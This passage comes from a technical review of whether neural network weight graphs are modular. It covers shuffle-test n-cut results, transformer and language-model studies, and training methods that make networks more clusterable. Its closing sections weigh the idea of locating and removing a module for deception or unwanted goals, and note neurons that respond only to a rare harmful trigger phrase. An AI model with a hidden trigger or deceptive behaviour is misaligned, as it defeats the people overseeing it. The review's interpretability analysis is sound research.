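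The comparison also includes only one trained copy of each model. The p-value measures how unusual one set of weights is among its own shuffles, so it cannot show whether a second ResNet-34, trained from a different random start, would also pass. Six networks from three related families are a small sample. VGG networks failed the test on CIFAR-10 unless they were both pruned and trained with dropout, so the training method and the data seem to matter as well as the architecture.

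### A vision transformer

The closest test on a transformer is in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), which studied DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. Zhang built a separate graph for each of the model's 12 MLP blocks. The nodes are the block's 768 inputs from the residual stream, its 3,072 hidden neurons and its 768 outputs back to the stream. Zhang divided each graph into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with those of 20 shuffled copies.

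This avoids the hardest choices in turning a transformer into a graph, but the graphs leave out attention, and no group can span multiple blocks. The numbers in the residual stream are also still questionable as nodes because of the rotation problem.

The table gives the average gap over the 12 blocks. Wanda pruning removes weights whose size multiplied by their typical input is small, while magnitude pruning removes weights based on size alone. Zhang retrained the pruned models to recover some of their accuracy.

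| Model | Gap to full shuffles | Gap to topology-preserving shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.27 | – |
| Magnitude, 70% pruned | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Wanda, 70% pruned | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Wanda, 90% pruned | 1.03 | 0.48 |

The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002, so the average gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The gaps varied across the network. In the unpruned model, the gap was 0.45 in each of the first three blocks and 0.10 in the ninth. Retraining the model without pruning it left the average gap at 0.27, so the extra training does not explain the increase.

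Pruning increased these blocks' advantage over the shuffled networks, as it did for the MLPs but not for the small CNNs. This makes sense because an MLP block is a small fully connected network. At 90% pruning, the advantage was about as large as for pruned MNIST MLPs with dropout.

Fragments may have contributed here too. Groups containing fewer than 1% of their block's nodes made up 20% of all groups in the unpruned model and about 40% after pruning, though together they never held more than 1.5% of the nodes. A single extra fragment in the trained graph could widen the gap by almost 1, so fragments could account for much of the increase unless the shuffled copies had as many. Topology-preserving shuffles keep any fragment that pruning has cut off completely, so such fragments cannot explain the remaining gap of 0.48, but fragments that still have a few very weak connections could.

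Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about a single class, such as alligators. Pruning did not make these sets smaller, although it made the weights more clusterable.

### Language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared the n-cut of a language model's weight graph with the n-cuts of shuffled copies. Several studies have looked for modules in language models with other methods.

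The nearest to a weight graph is by Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, who mapped GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The map covers every pair of components in which one writes to the residual stream and the other can later read what it wrote. If W is the matrix with which the first component writes and R the matrix with which the second reads, their coupling is

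C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction that one writes in and the direction that the other reads from. Neither rotating the stream nor rescaling a neuron changes it, so it solves two of the problems that make a transformer's raw weights hard to use.

If one component's directions were rotated at random, the square of the coupling, C², would average exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, this chance level corresponds to a coupling of about 0.04. Between 70% and 89% of pairs of attention heads were far from chance, some coupled unusually strongly and others unusually weakly.

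Wang then grouped the heads into communities. One community contained all five of the model's induction heads, which help it repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Disabling that community reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%. This is good evidence that grouping heads by their weights can identify a real function.

But the chance level applies to each pair separately. A network could have thousands of unusually strong pairs without dividing into groups, and Guimerà and colleagues showed that a search for communities finds some even in a random graph. A test equivalent to shuffling would rotate every component's directions at random, rebuild the graph, search it for communities again and compare the scores. Since the coupling already accounts for rotation and scale, this may be the easiest way to test a language model fairly.

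In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) tested whether models use different neurons for different subjects. They studied a vision transformer and the language model Mistral 7B. For each kind of text, they switched off neurons, starting with those most active on it relative to other text, until Mistral's accuracy at predicting the next word fell by 20%. Switching off the neurons selected for medical papers also worsened its answers to questions on anatomy and clinical knowledge, but hardly affected its answers on many other subjects.

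Pochinkov and colleagues also clustered the neurons in each layer by their incoming weights, using a form of k-means that makes all clusters the same size. This method returns clusters even when the weights have little structure, so the results need a baseline. The baseline was one randomly initialized copy of each model. Trained and untrained networks differ in both the sizes of their weights and how those weights are arranged, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Still, the neurons selected for different subjects overlapped in a similar pattern in the untrained models, so some of the apparent specialization did not come from training.

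Other studies group neurons by their activity. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each text in a set. They then sorted neurons and texts into modules at the same time, so that each module's neurons were highly active on its texts. Maximizing activity alone could produce one huge module and many tiny ones, like the fragments that distort the n-cut, so they multiplied their score by a second term that falls sharply if any module is very small. A similar term might make the n-cut more reliable.

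Yu and colleagues compared their modules with those from other clustering algorithms, including spectral clustering, and their own modules scored higher. This comparison shows which algorithm is best at finding such modules, but not whether the models are more modular than expected by chance. The modules also do not describe the wiring, since neurons can be active together without being connected.

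*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) groups units whose activity is correlated, then measures how well the groups account for the way small changes in a layer's input alter its output. As a chance baseline, it uses 100 random divisions into groups of the same sizes. Because the test uses a different property from the one that produced the groups, beating the random divisions shows that correlated units tend to share influence. But every division is of the same trained network, whereas a shuffle test measures how well a randomized network divides.

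### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, neurons feed back into one another and any neuron can connect to any other, so there are no layers that could be mistaken for clusters.

In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) clustered the weights of recurrent networks after training each one on 20 simple tasks involving memory and decisions. Under Dale's principle, a biological neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all. The researchers built a network that obeys this rule but can learn which neurons excite and which inhibit, and they expected it to become more modular than an ordinary recurrent network.

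Two forms of spectral clustering divided the neurons into groups, taking account of the sign and direction of each weight. A signed version of Newman's Q scored each division. It rewards positive weights inside groups and penalizes negative ones, in both cases relative to what the neurons' total weights would predict. The network that obeyed Dale's principle scored highest with both forms of clustering.

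This score controls for uneven totals, which Filan and colleagues' shuffles do not, but it does not account for the effect of the search. Wang and colleagues tried every number of groups from 2 to 10, with five restarts each, and kept the division with the highest score. This procedure would produce a positive score for a random network too. The network that obeyed Dale's principle was also much sparser than the others, and sparser random networks tend to have higher modularity, so its lead might come partly from having fewer substantial weights. Shuffling each network's weights and repeating the search would show how much of the lead remains. This would take very little computation because each network has only 64 recurrent neurons by default.

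## Training networks to be more clusterable

Dropout and pruning lower the n-cut as a side effect. Filan and colleagues also tried to lower it deliberately, either by adding a term to the loss or by changing the initial weights. These experiments test what the n-cut measures, because we know what lowered it and can check what else changed in the network.

### A penalty on eigenvalues

The penalty adds some of the smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the loss. These eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, and by the higher-order Cheeger inequality, a kth eigenvalue close enough to zero guarantees a good division into k groups. The n-cut itself is hard to put in a loss function because it depends on which group each neuron belongs to, and the groups change in jumps as the weights change.

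Training also needs to know how an eigenvalue responds to each weight. The matrix D⁻¹L is not symmetric, so Filan and colleagues work with D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), which is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues. If a symmetric matrix S has distinct eigenvalues, and u is the eigenvector for λ, scaled to length 1, then

∂λ/∂S = u uᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of this outer product is u_i u_j. Changing S slightly also changes u, but the change in u has no first-order effect on λ.

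The chain rule then gives the gradient for each weight. It is easiest to read in terms of f_i = u_i/√d_i, the number that the relaxed clustering problem assigns to neuron i. For the edge between neurons i and j,

∂λ/∂A_ij = (f_i − f_j)² − λ(f_i² + f_j²)

Multiplying by the sign of the weight gives the gradient for the weight itself. Training shrinks an edge when its two neurons have very different values, because the first term dominates, and strengthens it when their values are similar, because the second term does. In the toy network with two lanes, the gradient of the second eigenvalue is 0.41 for each edge between the lanes and −0.04 for each edge within a lane.

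The derivation in appendix A.9 of the 2021 paper appears to contain an error that halves a weight's effect on the degrees of its two neurons. The smallest eigenvalue is zero in every graph, so its gradient must be zero, but the printed formula gives a nonzero value. In a case like the toy network, the formula would still shrink edges between groups and strengthen edges inside them.

Filan and colleagues normalized the weights after each training step so that rescaling neurons alone could not lower the penalty. But the penalty could still fall without the neurons forming groups. If a neuron's fixed norm is concentrated in a few large incoming weights and the others shrink toward zero, the graph becomes easier to cut, regardless of which weights are large.

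### What the penalty did

Computing the eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem that the researchers noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They therefore tested the penalty on a small MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. The table gives averages for ten networks trained with the penalty and ten trained without it.

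| Penalty | Pruned | Trained | Shuffled | Lower than all shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty made networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, as Filan and colleagues conclude, but only after pruning. Before pruning, it lowered the networks' n-cut by 1.09 and that of their shuffled copies by 1.90, so the penalized networks were, on average, less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights. Training had satisfied the penalty mainly by changing the sizes of the weights.

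After pruning, the penalty lowered the trained score by 1.60 and the shuffled score by 1.12, so about 70% of the improvement still came from the sizes of the weights. The rest widened the gap between the two scores from 0.32 to 0.80. The penalty also raised the error rate of the pruned networks from 6.6% to 10.4%, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy as small. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the penalized networks by 6.3 percentage points and that of the others by only 2.3.

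Fragments may also have contributed to the low scores, since three of them would satisfy the penalty as well as a split into quarters. They are a particular risk because the network has only 251 neurons, which average fewer than ten connections each after pruning. The n-cut at k = 4, together with the sizes of the four groups, would have tested this penalty more directly.

The comparison may also mix two changes, because the networks trained without the penalty probably kept their raw scales.

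### Starting with clusters in place

The second method changes only the starting weights. After the usual random initialization, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by β, a number between 0 and 1, and the weights between neurons with the same tag by

1 + (1 − β)(c − 1)

From then on, they trained the network as usual. For MLPs they used c = 10 and β = 0.6, which multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About one pair of neurons in ten shares a tag, so the average weight size stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). For CNNs they used β = 0.8, which gives factors of 0.8 and 2.8.

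The table compares these networks with the ones that started from ordinary random weights. Each figure is an average over five networks.

| Network | Pruned | Ordinary start | Shuffled | Clusterable start | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | No | 10.024 | 10.165 | 8.718 | 10.065 |
| MLP, MNIST | Yes | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5.750 | 9.200 |
| MLP, Fashion | No | 9.884 | 10.080 | 8.746 | 10.022 |
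| MLP, Fashion | Yes | 8.687 | 9.032 | 6.265 | 9.065 |
| CNN, MNIST | No | 10.687 | 10.673 | 10.528 | 10.658 |
| CNN, MNIST | Yes | 10.462 | 10.034 | 10.148 | 10.001 |
| CNN, Fashion | No | 10.643 | 10.671 | 10.574 | 10.662 |
| CNN, Fashion | Yes | 10.377 | 10.060 | 10.357 | 10.034 |

Every MLP with a clusterable start had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. In the pruned MNIST networks, 48% of a typical group's connection weight went to other groups, compared with 74% after an ordinary start. The shuffled networks' n-cuts barely changed, so almost all of the improvement came from the arrangement of the weights, unlike the improvement from the eigenvalue penalty. Test accuracy was almost the same (98.3% against 98.4% for the pruned MNIST networks).

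Pruning strengthened the effect because the weights between tags started out small. If the starting weights were spread evenly around zero and training did not change them, keeping the largest tenth of the weights between two hidden layers would leave nearly nine in ten of the surviving connections within a tag. Training does change the weights, and the pixels and outputs have no tags, so the real share is lower.

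The researchers had assigned the tags at random, so they contained no information about digits or clothes. Yet this initialization gave the standard MLP its lowest n-cut of any condition. A low n-cut, even one far below those of the shuffled networks, can therefore be left over from the initial weights. Training may still have given the tagged groups separate functions, but the n-cut does not show whether it did.

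### Why it failed in convolutional networks

The clusterable initialization had a much smaller effect in the small CNNs. Before pruning, all ten networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, but the gaps were only about 0.1, or one percentage point of a typical group's connection weight. After pruning, none of the ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles.

Part of the reason is the gentler setting of β. But even with β = 0.8, about 28% of the connection weight would lie within tags instead of 10%, which should have lowered the starting n-cut at k = 12 to roughly 9.2, compared with about 10.9 for an ordinary untrained CNN. After training, the clusterable initialization lowered the n-cut by only 0.16 on MNIST and 0.07 on Fashion-MNIST. Training seems to have erased more than 90% of the initial reduction, perhaps because the filters work better when they draw on many channels.

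None of the five VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 from a clusterable initialization was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, before or after pruning. This is weak evidence about whether the method works, because the shuffled copies scored 3.9 before pruning and 3.6 after it, as low as the shuffled copies of plain VGG networks, which had probably broken into fragments. VGG networks trained with dropout would be a fairer test, since their shuffled copies score about 8. The 2021 paper's conclusion states that regularization also failed to make CNNs more clusterable, but gives no figures for this.

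### Penalizing connections between fixed groups

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, took a more direct route. They divided the neurons on both sides of a layer of weights into groups and trained the network to keep the weight inside the groups. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues extended this work to transformers and defined the clusterability of a layer as

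C = Σ W_ij² (pairs in the same group) / Σ W_ij² (all pairs)

C is 1 if no connections run between groups, and about 1/k if k equal groups are chosen at random. It covers one layer of weights at a time, whereas the n-cut covers the whole graph.

The 2024 paper used the same ratio without the squares and called it "enmeshment", although a high value meant that the groups were barely enmeshed. Squaring changes the ratio a lot, so values from the two papers are not directly comparable. For example, just after a clusterable initialization with β = 0.6, about 46% of the weight between two hidden layers lies within tags, but 87% of the squared weight does.

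Golechha and colleagues first adapted spectral clustering to a single layer and measured the clusterability of networks trained in the usual way. A CNN trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6 with two groups, not far above the 0.5 expected from random groups. They called such networks highly enmeshed. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two groups, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight.

The last two Pythia scores are slightly below the random values of 0.25 and 0.125, which is odd for an algorithm that searches for good groups. This may be because the published algorithm clusters a layer's input neurons and output neurons separately and doesn't pair each input group with an output group. If a layer had two completely disconnected modules but the algorithm numbered the output groups in the opposite order, C would be 0 instead of 1. If the code also lacks a pairing step, these scores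 would understate how modular ordinary networks are. The broad conclusion is still plausible, because in the pruned MNIST MLPs too, about three quarters of a typical group's weight connects it to neurons outside the group.

To raise C, Golechha and colleagues subtract λC from the usual loss, where λ sets the weight given to C. In 2024 they trained the network for one pass through the data, found groups with spectral clustering, and trained for ten more passes with the new loss. C reached 0.99 with similar performance. In 2025 they skipped the clustering and divided the neurons into equal blocks in numerical order, usually before any training, because groups found by clustering gave no lasting advantage. The network can adapt to arbitrary groups, much as the MLPs adapted to random tags. Soligo and colleagues, who penalized long connections, also imposed a layout in advance, but it did not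 fix the borders of the groups.

The method raised C in every kind of network they tried:

- In small image classifiers, they applied it to a layer of 64 by 64 weights, divided into four groups.
- A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly with every component completely clusterable.
- They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and measured how far C could rise in each MLP block before performance suffered. The matrices that read from the residual stream could usually reach higher values than those that write to it.
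- Two passes of fine-tuning raised C in Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97 with four groups, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight.

The addition network is the most informative case, because other researchers had already worked out how an ordinary transformer solves this task. The ordinary transformer represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Golechha and colleagues found a very similar pattern of frequencies in the clustered network and concluded that it had learned the same algorithm. If so, C can reach its maximum without the algorithm changing. The evidence covers only how the network represents its inputs, so later steps could still differ.

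### Smaller circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that is needed for a particular behavior. Golechha and colleagues found the circuit for a given class by repeatedly removing connections that did not contribute to recognizing that class, then counted the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61.25% more weights than the clustered network's. On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuits were larger for all ten classes, by an average of about 38%.

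These percentages describe circuits that were already tiny. In the CIFAR-10 network, each contained less than 1% of the weights, with or without clustering. The clustered layer has only 4,096 of that network's about 267,000 weights.

The loss alone should cause some reduction. With four groups, three quarters of the layer's weights run between groups, and the loss pushes these toward zero. A procedure that removes unimportant connections will then remove more of them. The reduction could make a network easier to study whatever its cause, but it does not show that the grouping helped. A control network with the same number of weights pushed toward zero, but in scattered positions, would separate the effect of modularity from that of sparsity.

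Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that modular layers are simpler. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer of n neurons grows exponentially with n, and many researchers think that networks represent features as such directions. If each feature had to stay inside one group, a layer of 64 neurons in four groups would have room for exponentially fewer features.

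A modular weight matrix does not confine features to groups. Suppose that each of 64 neurons in one layer connects only to its counterpart in the next, with a weight of 1. The weight matrix is perfectly modular, with 64 separate groups, yet the layer passes on every pattern of activity unchanged, including a feature spread over all 64 neurons.

Their other argument concerns the regions of input space within which a ReLU network is linear. They add up the number of on-and-off patterns available to each group of neurons, but for independent groups these numbers should be multiplied, because each pattern in one group can occur with any pattern in another. For example, three neurons that each read a separate input divide the input space into eight regions, but adding two for each neuron gives only six. The experiments are therefore better evidence for smaller circuits than the theory is.

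### What happened to the claim of specialization

The 2024 abstract says that the clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits", and the first version of the 2025 paper makes nearly the same claim. In July 2025, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper, explaining that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well, and referred readers to the newer paper. The current version of the newer paper, titled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that clustered models show no more task specialization than ordinary ones but form smaller circuits.

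The original evidence for specialization came from switching groups on and off. A group is sufficient for a class if the network still recognizes that class with only that group on, and necessary if the network fails to recognize the class with only that group off. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one group was both sufficient and necessary for trucks, and another was for deer. The group that mainly recognized ships also helped with airplanes and birds, and Golechha and colleagues suggested that it might respond to pointed front ends.

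Both early papers show these results only for the clustered network. An ordinary network cut into the same four arbitrary blocks might also become less accurate on trucks when one block is turned off, because 16 neurons are unlikely to matter equally to all ten classes. Without that comparison, the plots can't show that the clustering caused the specialization. The clustered network classified more than 95% of the images in every class correctly. With only one convolutional layer, it almost certainly could not do this on new images, so the test probably used its training images.

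The GPT-2 experiment included an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same text. Golechha and colleagues took predictions that each model got right and repeated them with only one of the four groups switched on. In the ordinary model, about 30% of these predictions failed no matter which group was on, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. They first saw this as a sign of specialization, since most predictions seemed to need only one or two groups.

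Their appendix defines the count differently, as the number of the four groups that fail when left on alone. The clustered model had many cases in which only one group failed, so each of the other three was enough by itself. If the groups were specialized, one should succeed and the other three should fail. The clustered model's groups seem to be largely interchangeable, at least for these predictions. They may do much the same work, or fine-tuning may have moved the work to the attention blocks and the residual stream, which stayed on throughout.

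## What "more clusterable than chance" shows

Someone who reads that a network is more clusterable than chance may conclude that it has modules, that the modules do different jobs, and that an engineer could find a dangerous one and remove it. This reasoning makes four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The weights in each layer are not arranged at random.
2. The network divides into groups that are largely self-contained.
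3. The groups do different jobs.
4. People can use the groups to make a system safer.

The shuffle test provides direct evidence only for the first claim.

### A nonrandom arrangement

If a trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, chance is a poor explanation for how its weights are arranged, but many nonrandom arrangements have no modules. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012), a study of tree-shaped networks, warns that a significant result does not make the groups "meaningful", because the test compares them with only one particular null model. Its example is a regularly branching tree, which can differ significantly from random graphs with the same number of links at each node just because it is orderly.

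A neural network without modules can still be more clusterable than its shuffled versions if its neurons have uneven total weights. The same can happen if a weight matrix has low rank, meaning that every neuron's incoming weights are a mixture of the same few patterns. For example, suppose a layer connects 256 neurons to 256 others. Each neuron has a direction in a plane, the directions are spaced evenly around a circle, and the weight between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their directions. This matrix has rank two, and it has no natural groups because every neuron has close neighbors on both sides around the circle.

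If we prune the smallest 90% of these weights, each neuron stays connected to the tenth of the other layer whose directions are closest to its own (opposite directions count as the same because the graph ignores signs). The remaining weights are nearly equal. If we cut the circle into 12 equal arcs, about 30% of a typical group's connection weight goes to other groups, which gives an n-cut of 3.6. Random matrix theory implies that in a shuffled copy this share is at least about 57% for any division into 12 groups, so the layer would pass the test easily. But we could move all 12 borders around the circle by the same amount and get practically the same score, so the groups are just slices of a continuous arrangement.

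Training could plausibly produce something similar. In plain gradient descent, each example changes a layer's weights by a rank-one matrix, and similar examples change them in similar ways. Nobody appears to have checked how much of real networks' clusterability comes from low rank.

A stability check would help tell slices from modules. The guide *Community detection in networks* (2016) describes clustering many resampled versions of a network and counting how often the same nodes end up together. For a weight graph, one could change every weight slightly and repeat the clustering. The borders in the circular example would probably move from run to run, whereas neurons in real modules should stay together. The n-cut alone can't distinguish these cases, because a continuous arrangement can also have a low n-cut.

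### How self-contained the groups are

The table shows the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups (the n-cut divided by the number of groups) for several of the networks that Filan and colleagues divided into 12 groups.

| Network | Share leaving the group | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, untrained | 85–87% | – |
| MLP, MNIST, unpruned | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
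| MLP, MNIST, pruned, L2 penalty | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned, dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned, clusterable start | 47.9% | 76.7% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Among MNIST networks that started from ordinary random weights, the evidence for modularity is strongest for pruned networks trained with dropout. Pruned networks trained with an L2 penalty were about as clusterable, but only three of the five were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Even with dropout, about 70% of a typical group's connection weight goes to other groups, about 16 percentage points less than in an untrained network. Slightly more than half of that reduction also appears in the shuffled copies, so it comes from the sizes of the weights. The remaining 7.5 points come from their arrangement.

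A typical group in a trained network sends 70% of its connection weight to other groups, but that weight is split among eleven of them. If all 12 groups have the same volume, a typical group keeps 30% of its weight and sends an average of 6.3% to each of the others, so it is nearly five times as strongly connected to itself as to another group. The ratio is a little over three in the shuffled copies and just under two in an untrained network. The trained networks therefore have more internal structure, but their groups still depend heavily on one another.

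Researchers have no accepted threshold for calling a network modular. One reasonable standard is that most of a group's connection weight stays within the group. The only MNIST networks in the table that meet this standard are those whose designers strengthened the connections within randomly chosen groups before training. Inception-V3 also meets it, but so do its shuffled copies.

The standard also depends on the number of groups. In the pruned MNIST networks with dropout, 46% of a typical group's connection weight leaves the group when there are 4 groups, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Having fewer groups makes each one larger, and larger groups keep more of their connections, so the share is hard to interpret without the number of groups.

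The average share of connection weight that groups send out can mislead when groups differ greatly in size. If a network has three fragments with no outside connections and nine large groups that each send out 80% of their weight, the average is 60%, although nearly everything in the network belongs to the large groups. A simple alternative is the total weight of edges between groups divided by the total weight of all edges. This gives almost exactly 80% here because it counts each group in proportion to its volume. Reporting both figures would reveal many cases in which fragments lower the n-cut.

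The researchers have described their results in different ways. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* called networks trained without dropout "still rather monolithic" when they were divided into 4 groups, with about half of a typical group's connection weight going to other groups. The abstract of *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable". Except for Inception-V3, the shares in the table fit "still rather monolithic" better.

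### Whether the groups do different jobs

To test the groups' functions, Hod and colleagues divided each group by layer, switched off one piece at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from switching off 19 random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer. Clustering by weights found more pieces that were highly important than expected by chance, but results for the typical piece varied. Compared with switching off a random set, switching off a typical piece reduced accuracy by roughly a quarter more in the standard MLP, but only about half as much in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers also created images to excite all the neurons in a piece at once. In most of the networks, more pieces than expected responded strongly, which suggests that their neurons detect related features, though the typical advantage was small (about 9% in VGG-16). The pieces did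 not generally correspond to classes, since switching one off often affected the classes more evenly than switching off a random set did.

These results make the third claim plausible for some groups, but they don't establish it for a whole network. A group can be important because it does one job that nothing else can do, or because it contributes to many jobs. Hod and colleagues describe their method as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study. The method does not identify what a group does.

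Other experiments show that the link between a network's connections and the functions of its parts can be weak. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found, using three different measures of specialization, that only extreme separation between modules ensures that they specialize. The paper notes that this may be a problem for connectomics, which maps the wiring of brains partly to learn how they work.

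The third claim also depends on what it means for two neurons to do the same job. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* compared groupings based on how neurons respond to inputs with groupings based on how they affect the output. It used four measures of each kind on the same hidden layers of 249 trained networks. Measures of the same kind usually produced fairly similar groupings, but measures of different kinds produced groupings with little in common. The same was true in untrained networks, and training reduced the difference only slightly.

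A network may have no single true set of modules, because neurons can be grouped by what they detect or by what they cause. For example, two neurons might both respond to curved strokes, but one raises the score for "8" and the other raises the score for "3". They belong together under the first grouping but not the second. Weight graphs contain both incoming and outgoing connections, so their clusters may be a compromise that matches neither grouping well. An analyst who wants to know which neurons detect a feature may need different groups from one who wants to change the network's behavior.

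### Weights and the flow of information

A more basic objection is that the weight graph doesn't measure information flow. Modules should exchange a lot of information internally and little with one another, but a connection with a large weight may carry little. Suppose the next layer depends only on whether a neuron is on or off. If the neuron is on for half of the inputs, it can convey 1 bit per input. If it is on for nine inputs in ten, it can convey 0.47 bits, and if a large negative bias keeps it off for every input, it conveys nothing. The neuron's edges can have the same weights in all three cases because the graph leaves out the biases.

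Mutual information, which can be measured by running the network, is the number of bits that one neuron's activation reveals about another's. Two neurons can have high mutual information even if neither sends any signal to the other. If one part of a network detects snow and another detects skis, the two will often be active on the same photographs even if no connection runs between them. Judged by mutual information, a network that performed two completely separate computations could thus look like a single module because the things it detects tend to occur together.

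A better measure would intervene in the network. We can set a neuron B to a chosen value, whatever the input, and see how a later neuron C responds. The information that B sends to C is then

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂[P(c | do(b)) / P*(c)]

where the sum runs over all values b and c. P(b) is how often B has the value b in normal use, and do(b) means that we set B to that value ourselves. P*(c) is how often C has the value c when we choose B's values at random with their normal frequencies. If B is on half the time and C always copies it, the formula gives 1 bit. If C's bias keeps it off whatever B does, the formula gives zero, however large the weight between them. If C responds to the same images as B but receives nothing from it, the formula also gives zero.

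Such a measure would come closer to what people mean by a module, but it takes a lot of computation. Every division of the network into groups requires new interventions, and a large network has far too many divisions to test them all. The result may also depend on which inputs the researcher chooses.

The 2020 preprint describes a cruder intervention on an MLP trained on Fashion-MNIST with pruning and dropout. The researchers divided the network into 10 groups, split the groups by layer, and identified the pieces whose removal clearly reduced accuracy. They then removed these pieces in pairs. If removing an early piece no longer reduced accuracy once a later piece was gone, they inferred that the early piece had sent all its useful output to the later one. By this reasoning, the pieces of one group seemed to send information to one another, as expected if strong connections carry information.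 But the experiment covered only one network, and the second removal may have had less effect because the first had already removed much of the network's accuracy.

The advantage of using weights is that they require little or no data. A network may contain neurons that respond only to a rare input, such as a particular phrase that triggers a harmful response. If no test input contains the phrase, a measure based on activations would treat these neurons as inactive, but their weights would still be in the graph. This matters most when analysts are concerned that a system might behave differently outside its tests. However, the graph would not reveal the trigger, or even that the neurons have one, so an analyst would still need another method to identify these neurons.

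Activation-based groups had no clear overall advantage over weight-based ones in Hod and colleagues' tests, so weights may be a usable substitute for information flow in many networks, even though they are a poor definition of it.

### Finding and removing a harmful module

The hope for safety comes partly from neuroscience. Damage to one brain region can impair speech while leaving other abilities mostly intact, so researchers can learn that the region matters for speech without understanding how it produces it. If a neural network had a region for deception or for pursuing unwanted goals, engineers might identify it, set its weights to zero, and retrain the network to recover any useful skills it had lost. This would require much less understanding than interpreting the network's individual computations. Engineers might also train a network to misbehave in a limited way, so that the misbehavior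 develops in a module they can then remove.

*decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* considers a network that learns two ways of generalizing from its training data, one wanted and one unwanted. If at least partly independent modules carried them out, researchers could look for a weight change that destroys the unwanted one and preserves the other. This would address the cause of the unwanted behavior instead of training against each symptom.

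The most basic assumption behind these proposals is that the unwanted behavior has its own part of the network. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which applies methods from neuroscience to AI, notes that research on locating functions in artificial networks is still at an early stage. It also points out that some brain regions have many functions, so the analogy with the brain does not guarantee a separate region for each behavior. Deception seems especially unlikely to have its own region, because it uses many of the same abilities as honest conversation, such as predicting what someone will believe.

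There are also reasons to expect artificial networks to be less modular than brains. Long connections in a brain take up space and slow down signals, so neurons that work together tend to sit close together. In an ordinary artificial network, any two neurons in neighboring layers can be connected equally easily. Pruning and connection penalties limit connections to some extent, but most networks in use have neither.

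Success at a complicated task does not prove that a network has modules. In the discussion of *internal interfaces are a high priority interpretability*, a commenter doubts the claim that machine-learning models must consist of specialized modules, as all software supposedly does. The commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, part of the database system MySQL, cites a function about 1,500 lines long. The commenter thinks large programs can work without clear module boundaries, and that one should even expect this by default. If programs written by people can lack such boundaries, so can networks shaped by gradient descent.

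Even if the behavior has its own part of the network, that part must match a group that clustering can find. None of the studies of image classifiers tests this for anything like deception. A strong division in the weights may not be enough to make the groups specialize. Golechha and colleagues first reported that the groups in their highly clusterable networks had specialized, but the current version of their 2025 paper reports no more task specialization than in ordinary networks.

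Engineers must also know which group to remove. The weights don't label the groups, so someone has to observe the unwanted behavior and find out which group affects it. This gives up much of the advantage of using weights, because an analyst can cluster a network without triggering a rare behavior but would probably have to trigger it to find the group that affects it.

Removing the group must then leave the rest of the network working. The shares for the pruned MNIST networks with dropout give a rough idea of the damage. If the 12 groups have equal volumes, removing one takes away an average of 6.3% of the connection weight of the other eleven. Removing a random twelfth of the network would take away about 8.3%, so removing a group found by clustering does only about a quarter less damage. This comparison ignores what the connections do, but it shows that the groups are far from being parts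 that one can simply remove.

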